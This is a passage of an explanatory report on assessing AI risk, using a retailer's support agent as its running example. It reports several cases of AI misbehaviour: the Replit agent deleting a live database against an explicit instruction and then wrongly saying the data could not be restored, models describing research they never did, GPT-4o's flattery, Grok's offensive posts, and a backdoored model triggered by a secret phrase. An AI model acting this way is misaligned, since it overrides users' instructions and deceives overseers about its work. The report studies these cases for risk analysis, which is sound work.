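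Han and Takahashi studied models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Derivatives of one Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, while derivatives of one Qwen model showed no average loss. The Llama figure overstates the usual damage because the eight models it averages include the raw model from before instruction training and another that lost 14 points. The other six lost 1.25 points on average. The sample is small and includes models that people had deliberately made unsafe.

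By contrast, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tested medical safety in Japanese, found that medical fine-tuning lowered one model's score from 5.60 to 4.50 and a larger model's from 6.40 to 4.85.

The objection seems right about the average, and emergent misalignment looks rare outside experiments that use deliberately bad data. Wang and colleagues found that training on natural human data produced broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the new one had become slightly incoherent. But the retailer has one agent, which could change a lot in either direction even if the average change is zero. A retailer whose old chats include many wrong refusals should worry more than the average alone would justify. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was subtly wrong.

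### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

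OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the launch:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked good.
- The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

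None of the launch tests measured flattery. The scores were good, and OpenAI launched the model despite its testers' vague unease. The trial with users couldn't have shown whether that unease was justified, or guarded against flattery, because people often like being flattered and so flattery tends to improve the results.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will test models for flattery before launch, and that concerns about behaviour can block a launch even when they are hard to measure.

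### Grok's offensive posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a change to the code supplying Grok's instructions unexpectedly restored old ones at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The old instructions were for Grok to be unafraid of offending people, match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging.

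Staff noticed the posts the next morning and found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. According to xAI, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. X was by then facing public anger, and it deleted some of the posts several hours after they appeared, according to an AFP report carried by ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). xAI later removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

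This account may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already edited Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI didn't include that instruction among those it blamed. If it contributed, the sequence began days earlier than the company said. Only xAI could run the experiments needed to settle this.

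### How long detection takes

| | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 24–25 April 2025 | About 11 p.m., 7 July 2025 |
| Company saw the problem | By 27 April | Morning of 8 July |
| First remedy | Edited instructions, late on 27 April | Disabled the chatbot after 16 hours |
| From change to recognition | Two to three days | Roughly half a day or less |

OpenAI took longer even though it was watching for problems after the launch. Grok's posts were public and plainly offensive, whereas a flattering reply appears in a private chat and may please its reader. Both companies had very large numbers of users who could complain. The Arkansas home-care algorithm had far fewer, and its error lasted until a lawsuit exposed it.

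The retailer's case is closer to the Arkansas one. Suppose the retailer reads 50 randomly chosen chats a day. If a change introduces a fault into 2 per cent of chats, there is a 64 per cent chance that the first day's sample contains an example (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the fault affects one chat in 1,000, the chance is only 5 per cent a day, and the first example will take about 20 days on average to appear. Whoever reads the chat also has to recognise the fault. A customer who receives a polite, confident refusal may never complain, and the chat will look fine to anyone who doesn't check the order.

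### What a retest would have to cover

The retailer should run the same tests several times on both the old and new versions, because results can vary by chance. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training) moved a model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. Small tests are also imprecise. If the agent gives in to 2.5 per cent of manipulations, a test of 1,000 manipulations will usually give a figure between 1.5 and 3.5 per cent. It would probably detect a doubling to 5 per cent but could easily miss a rise to 3 per cent.

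One overall safety score isn't enough to assess a fine-tuned model. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one specific behaviour, most often deception. For the support agent, the retailer would want separate results for manipulation, wrong refusals, wrong payments, leaked addresses and false statements about customers' rights. The retailer should also include some questions unrelated to refunds, since emergent misalignment appears outside the subject of the training.

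The barriers need retesting with the new agent in place. The new agent's messages should go through the filter, and the reviewer should again see only those that the filter misses.

Tests can't find every fault, especially in weights that a stranger has modified. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2 per cent of harmful requests, but to 63.3 per cent when the request included a secret phrase. A retailer that downloads a modified model would need to know the phrase to find the fault, so it also needs to know who made the changes and how.

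The retailer can run the tests on its own fine-tuning before launch, but it can test a provider's update only if the provider gives notice and keeps the old version available for a while. Someone who edits the standing instructions can test the edit within hours, and the Grok case is a good reason to test even edits of a few lines.

A full retest after every small edit would be expensive, and the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effects. The retailer could instead base the amount of testing on what the agent can do. If the agent can only answer questions about opening hours, a short test is probably enough. If it can move money, the retailer could try each new version on a small share of chats first and keep the old version ready to replace it. The £5,000 daily cap on refunds would still limit the loss if the new version was faulty.

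## Confident errors

A model can start a harmful sequence even when nobody has attacked or altered it. In the retailer's event trees, ordinary wrong answers led to 60 wrongful payments a year, while manipulation led to 0.3. A confident error is a false output that gives no sign of doubt, such as the tenfold dose in the hospital leaflet. Many people call these hallucinations. Without a sign of doubt, people are less likely to check the output. If the leaflet had included a note that the dose was uncertain, the pharmacist would probably have looked it up.

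### How training produces false answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors first to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. The paper compares answering a question correctly with judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Answering is in a sense harder, because it requires an implicit judgement about every answer the model might give.

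To make this precise, they turn a language model into a judge of answers. They look up the probability that the model would give a particular answer and count the answer as "valid" if that probability is above a cut-off. They then imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half valid answers and half random wrong ones. The model's own error rate has a lower limit that depends on how often the judge is mistaken:

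error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

*V* is the number of acceptable answers to a question, *E* is the number of plausible wrong ones, and the cut-off is 1/*E*. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low imitates its training text less well.

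The judge's mistakes cause errors in the model's answers in two ways. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model assigns that answer a substantial probability and will sometimes produce it. When the judge rejects a valid answer, the model assigns that answer too little probability, and in a well-calibrated model the missing probability goes to other unlikely answers, most of which are wrong.

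The effect can be large. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5 per cent. If the judge is mistaken 10 per cent of the time and δ is zero, the model will give a wrong date at least 19.5 per cent of the time.

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen the date in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the text by counting those that appear exactly once. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

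*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, treats a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it says something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 paper separates valid answers from wrong ones but still assumes that all the training text is valid. Its formula therefore doesn't cover any additional errors that a model copies from its sources.

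The theory also doesn't imply that a finished product must make errors. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes one, although it would imitate human text poorly. Developers train models further after pretraining, and could in principle teach them to abstain in the same way.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai and colleagues blame confident errors on the way developers grade models. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a falsehood.

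Suppose that a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing would pay even with a 1 per cent chance. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the model can expect 0.6 − (0.4 × 3), or −0.6 points, and should abstain. In general, with a chance *p* of being right and a penalty of *k* points, guessing pays only if:

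p > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of 3 therefore makes guessing worthwhile only above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 only above 90 per cent. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The grading method can change which model looks best. Suppose two models can both answer 70 out of 100 questions, but one abstains on the remaining 30 while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. Right-or-wrong grading puts the guesser ahead by 76 to 70, which gives developers who want to top a leaderboard a reason to train models that guess. If the grading also deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 4 and the cautious model would still score 70.

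The same grading favours definite wording, because "30 September" can earn a point that "sometime in autumn" can't. A model may therefore have some information about its own uncertainty that readers never see. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less well.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution. *Nature* published a version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the argument but notes that it is stronger for multiple-choice questions. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, whereas guessing on an open question improves the expected score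 only if the model has some information that makes its answer better than random.

It is less clear how much a change in scoring would achieve. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The paper shows that guessing raises scores but doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from benchmarks. The best evidence that incentives matter is *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" in training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

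That experiment changed the training, and a model might respond differently to a penalty written into a question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models on this and distinguishes abstaining from applying the stated threshold. Abstentions are also hard to count. One of the paper's grading rules counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains "not sure". That rule would count "I'm not sure, but you have 30 days to return it" as an abstention, even though a customer could still act on it.

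### How often 2026 models are wrong

Some confident errors have become much rarer. In 2023 researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of its citations were fake. When Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to newer models for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did. Errors in specialised subjects had lessened but not disappeared. The analysis is a blog post and has not been peer-reviewed (UA.News, *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*).

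Models do much worse on questions at the edge of what they can answer. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. That was a record at the time, but the model also had a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten, which is the share of the remaining 43 per cent of questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. It therefore gave wrong answers to a little under 39 per cent of all questions.

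Models also make false statements about their own work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open scientific problems each, according to Inc. Russia. About 114 of the 135 papers failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because the models described work they hadn't done. Some reported figures that contradicted their own logs. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also wrote 11 of the 21 that passed. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the judging would have to be very inaccurate for the true failure rate to be acceptable.

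The retailer can't use any of these rates in its event tree, because they come from literature reviews and work on open problems in plasma physics rather than customer service. To estimate its own rate, it would have to check a random sample of its agent's answers against the orders and the returns policy.

### When people accept wrong advice

A wrong answer does no harm until a person or another system acts on it, so preventing harm depends on checking the answer first. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, weakens that check.

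*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group saw sound advice throughout, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower, so training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. The trial was small and compared flawed advice only with sound advice, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better without AI.

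Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people working alone. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, people solved reasoning puzzles with an optional AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with working alone. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback didn't remove the effect.

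These results also explain why relying on the assistant can be sensible. Access raises accuracy by 25 points when the assistant is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, so it improves average accuracy as long as the assistant is right more than about 38 per cent of the time (15 ÷ 40). Puzzles are very different from medicine, and people may be more careful when a patient's health is at stake. But anyone who uses a generally reliable assistant has good reason to trust it, and will tend to keep trusting it when it is wrong.

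The 30 per cent miss rate of the retailer's reviewer may therefore hold only if she judges each refund herself. If her screen shows "recommended: approve" beside every request, the retailer should measure her miss rate again with that label in place. It could also have her record her own decision before she sees the agent's.

### A small error rate at high volume

Suppose a popular assistant gives a million answers a day, 0.1 per cent of them are seriously wrong, and 10 per cent of those errors go unchecked. That leaves 100 serious errors a day that people may act on (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1). A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce this number, because people may check its answers less often.

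| | Seriously wrong | Unchecked | Unchecked errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Better model, same checking | 0.05% | 10% | 50 |
| Better model, less checking | 0.05% | 30% | 150 |

The table also understates the number of errors that get through, because it assumes that every check works. In the first row, if checkers miss 30 per cent of the errors they look at, another 270 get through each day, for a total of 370.

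Individual users see almost none of this. A clinic that asks 50 questions a day would see a serious error about once every 20 days, and an unchecked one about once every 200 days. Its staff would reasonably conclude that the assistant is dependable. Many of the errors would be too minor to report, though small harms can accumulate across a society.

In scientific publishing, the use of language models may already be growing faster than their error rate is falling. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers. Papers with suspect references rose from 6.3 in every 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in early 2026, even though new models were inventing fewer citations over that period. Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed 85.8 per cent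 as fictitious. The audit can't show that AI produced them all, since authors also make mistakes, but wider use of language models, including older ones, is a likely reason for the rise.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented ones. Preprint moderators and journals failed to catch most of them.

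### Invented citations in court

Courts have better checks on AI errors than most readers do, because opposing lawyers gain by finding mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that deal with material made up by AI, and its total on 23 November 2026 was 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

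*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a brief in a personal injury case. The draft contained invented quotations, and his clerk caught some of them. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

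The clerk caught the mistake, but the lawyer used the system that had made it to correct it, so the correction was subject to the same weakness. The judge was the last check. By then the harm was mostly wasted time and a damaged reputation, and the court still granted part of the motion.

The harm is greater if a judge relies on an invented authority, because no opposing party checks a ruling before it takes effect. Charlotin records that a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

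New cases appear to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The fall may be real, but the latest figures will probably rise as he finds older decisions. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at an estimated 712 in the last days of 2025, so about a quarter of the earlier cases seem to have been added after 2025 ended.

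The total is also a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that courts probably miss many fabrications, don't mention others in their decisions, and often issue decisions that researchers can't easily find. No one knows how many filings involve AI, so the total can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Lawyers can now use free tools to check whether a cited case exists, but these may not detect when the model has misdescribed a real one. Specialist research tools that retrieve real documents also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which they erred 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect some errors of this kind to remain, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

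### The Deloitte report

Readers of a consultant's report have less reason to look for mistakes than an opposing lawyer does. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte's Australian firm for about A$440,000. The report was about a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

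The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version of the report disclosed that the firm had used a language model, though Deloitte didn't answer when the AP asked whether AI had produced the errors. The department said the report's recommendations were unchanged.

If the model did invent the references, Deloitte's reviewers and the department officials who accepted the report both missed them. A reader happened to spot the nonexistent book because he knew the work of its named author. An analyst shouldn't count such luck as a barrier. The department could instead have required a working link for every source and had someone open a sample of the links before paying.

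In June 2026, after the refund, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* reported similar faults in the work of another large consultancy.

### The deleted database

An agent can act directly on a confident error, leaving no document for anyone to check. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. By his account, it then ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

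The agent later wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". That explanation is generated text and is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also broke an explicit instruction, so it exceeded its authority as well as making an error. It was plainly making a confident error when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, because he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

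Had he believed the message, he might have lost the records permanently. The first mistake took effect without human approval, but the second could do harm only if he acted on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, a mistaken command during development would destroy only test data, regardless of what the agent had concluded from the empty results.

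## Sudden gains in capability

The last of CARMA's four examples of an initiating event is a sudden jump in what a system can do. A gain counts as a jump if it is large compared with what the last risk assessment assumed, so the same new model can be a jump for a retailer that last assessed its risks two years ago and a small step for one that did so last month.

The jump in capability can also happen outside the retailer's own system. For example, fraudsters might start using a better language model to write their claims. The retailer could test its fine-tuned support agent before using it, but it can't test the fraudsters' model first or delay its arrival, and it may never learn of the change.

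### An event, or a change in the other figures

To treat a jump in capability as an initiating event, the retailer has to estimate how often one happens. It might judge that once every two years, fraudsters get a model that is much better at deceiving its agent than the retailer had allowed for. An event tree could then branch on whether the retailer notices. But the worst outcome in that tree would be that nobody noticed, which isn't yet a loss.

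If a jump is a change in the hazard, it has no branch of its own and alters the figures already in the tree. In this invented case, fraudsters start sending more claims, and better written ones:

| | Before the jump | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at manipulation a year | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Agent gives in | 2.5% | 5% |
| Filter misses | 10% | 20% |
| Permission limit fails | 20% | 20% |
| Reviewer misses | 30% | 60% |
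| Wrongful payments a year | 0.3 | 7.2 |

The first five figures each triple at most, but wrongful payments rise 24-fold because the increases multiply. The agent, the filter and the reviewer get worse together in a common-cause failure that leaves only the permission limit unaffected.

The retailer needs both readings to estimate the cost of a jump. If jumps come *j* times a year, and each lasts *d* years before the retailer notices and repairs its barriers, then:

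extra payments a year = j × d × (F₁ − F₀)

Here F₀ and F₁ are the yearly rates of wrongful payments before and after the jump. If a jump occurs every two years and goes unnoticed for three months, the jumps add 0.5 × 0.25 × 6.9, or about 0.86, wrongful payments a year, nearly three times the original estimate. If the retailer notices within a month, the increase falls to about 0.29 a year.

*j* is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because jumps are rare and nothing suggests that they occur at a constant rate. The retailer has more control over *d*. The change reading is therefore the more useful of the two in practice, since it leads the retailer to work out how soon it would notice a jump.

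### Where a jump comes from

The most visible source of sudden gains is a new model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. It reports that the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Because the gain varied with difficulty, an analyst couldn't estimate it from a general statement that Astra was "much better at hacking".

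Capability may also jump when a developer updates a model without changing its name. In spring 2026 AISI received a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did noticeably better than the version AISI had already tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

Better tools or settings around an unchanged model can have as large an effect. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, originally dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. It also discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again at every turn.

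OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar, large effect in its own tests of Astra.

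The third source is an ability the model had all along but testers missed. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so customers had a stronger version of Sol than the one the official harness was measuring. A risk analyst who relied on the official score would have seen a jump in July 2026, although the product hadn't changed. In such a case, the analyst has to revise the estimates from the launch date onward, because the attackers' chances were higher from the start.

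Tests probably often miss abilities that a model has. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* points out that a test can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that the ability is absent. Testers also limit their tests to control costs and keep results comparable. In its standard set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task so that it can compare new results with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It allows 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks and expects that some models would still improve with more.

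### The dispute over emergence

In the best-known account of sudden abilities, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size and do much better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among the supposed cases. If such abilities are common, analysts can't foresee a dangerous one by extrapolating from earlier models' scores, because the scores stay flat until the ability appears.

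Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When they used measures that gave partial credit, such as the probability the model assigned to each correct token, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism in general terms. If a model of size *s* has an underlying score *Z* that varies from question to question, and it passes a question only when the score exceeds a mark τ, the benchmark reports:

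A(s) = P(Z > τ)

If the pass mark is 70 and a model's scores scatter around its average with a standard deviation of 5, then as the average rises in equal steps from 55 to 60, 65, 70 and 75, the pass rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16, 50 and 84 per cent. Someone who saw only the pass rates would think the model had barely improved at first and then improved suddenly.

Schaeffer's explanation has held up for some cases but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that researchers have since found sharp transitions in continuous measures too, including within single training runs.

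*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sudden gains in small language models of five sizes, with ten models of each size trained from different random starting points. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers by repeating an earlier part of it. The probability it gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, stayed close to zero for much of the training, then rose sharply within a short interval. The rise came at a different time in each run, and in some runs of the smaller models it never came. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

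The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism a model uses to choose which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers copied the later model's attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version recovered most of the ability. The earlier version was therefore already close to solving the task, though its test results showed almost no sign of it. It is hard to attribute this leap to how the test was scored, but the result may not carry over to dangerous abilities in the largest models, because the largest model studied had only 410 million parameters and each measurement used a single prompt.

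The dispute also matters less to a risk analyst than to a scientist. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to all-or-nothing scoring because it is misleading about how a model improves. But it is the right measure for many harms, because an attacker who needs every step to work may gain little from completing most of them.

### Steady progress and a 32-step attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. If each step has the same chance *p* of success, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is *p*³²:

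| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that improves from 90 to 98 per cent at each step becomes about 15 times as likely to complete the attack. An analyst who knew the success rate for each step could have foreseen the rise in completed attacks, but it would have looked like a jump to an analyst who recorded only whether attacks succeeded.

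AISI's results show the same contrast. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model on this test, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a little over a third more, and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that the later version had finished in 6 of 10.

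Both models finished less often than the simple formula predicts. If the success rate were the same at every step, an average of 16 steps would mean Opus 4.6 finished about two times in ten, and an average of 22 would mean Mythos Preview finished between four and five times. The later steps may be harder, or a model that gets stuck at one obstacle may tend to get stuck there every time, though ten attempts each are too few to be sure.

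The small number of attempts also makes the rise from 3 to 6 weak evidence of a gain. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, a difference of three or more would appear by chance in about one comparison in four. The later version also finished AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence that it improved, because no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

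### Jumps in 2026, and a steady index

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend, partly because the test had few tasks hard enough to show the models' limits. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

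The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was larger still. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a second harness, which has both the settings that helped Sol.

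Many reports compared that 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that Sol had scored on the standard harness, and credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW made this mistake in its own coverage. On the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much Astra's score depended on the harness. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on the effort setting. With the second harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. An analyst assessing what a model can do for an attacker should therefore find out which harness the attacker is likely to have.

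AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest result, from December 2026, on a simulated company network that is harder than The Last Ones, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

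Several things made the attack easier than a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and that nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. An error in a router's settings also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block. The error may have helped both Astra models on every run, so 23 successes out of 23 are weaker evidence than 23 fully independent successes would be. Sol's failures on the test can't show how the newer models would have done without the error.

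AISI nevertheless calls the results a floor for what these models can do, because bigger budgets or human help could produce better results. That is reasonable for the models' skill at this task, but the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have people watching for intruders.

A pass rate also can't show further improvement once a model passes every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both passed every attempt on Zero Energy, but the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 to $168, and the median time from 42.6 to 15.4 hours. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore carry out about two and a half times as many attacks.

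Broad measures of capability rose much more evenly over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the best models since September 2024.

An index can rise steadily even if models gain each skill suddenly, because it averages over many skills gained at different times. Extending Epoch's trend from GPT-5 would have predicted Astra's score to within about two points, but not that Astra would break into Zero Energy every time when Sol never could. An analyst can therefore use an index to judge roughly how fast models are improving, but not to predict which barrier will fail next.

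### Catching a jump before release

AI developers try to catch jumps by setting thresholds in advance and testing new models against them. OpenAI's rules, which it calls its Preparedness Framework, include a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The attacks must cover flaws of every level of severity.
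- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

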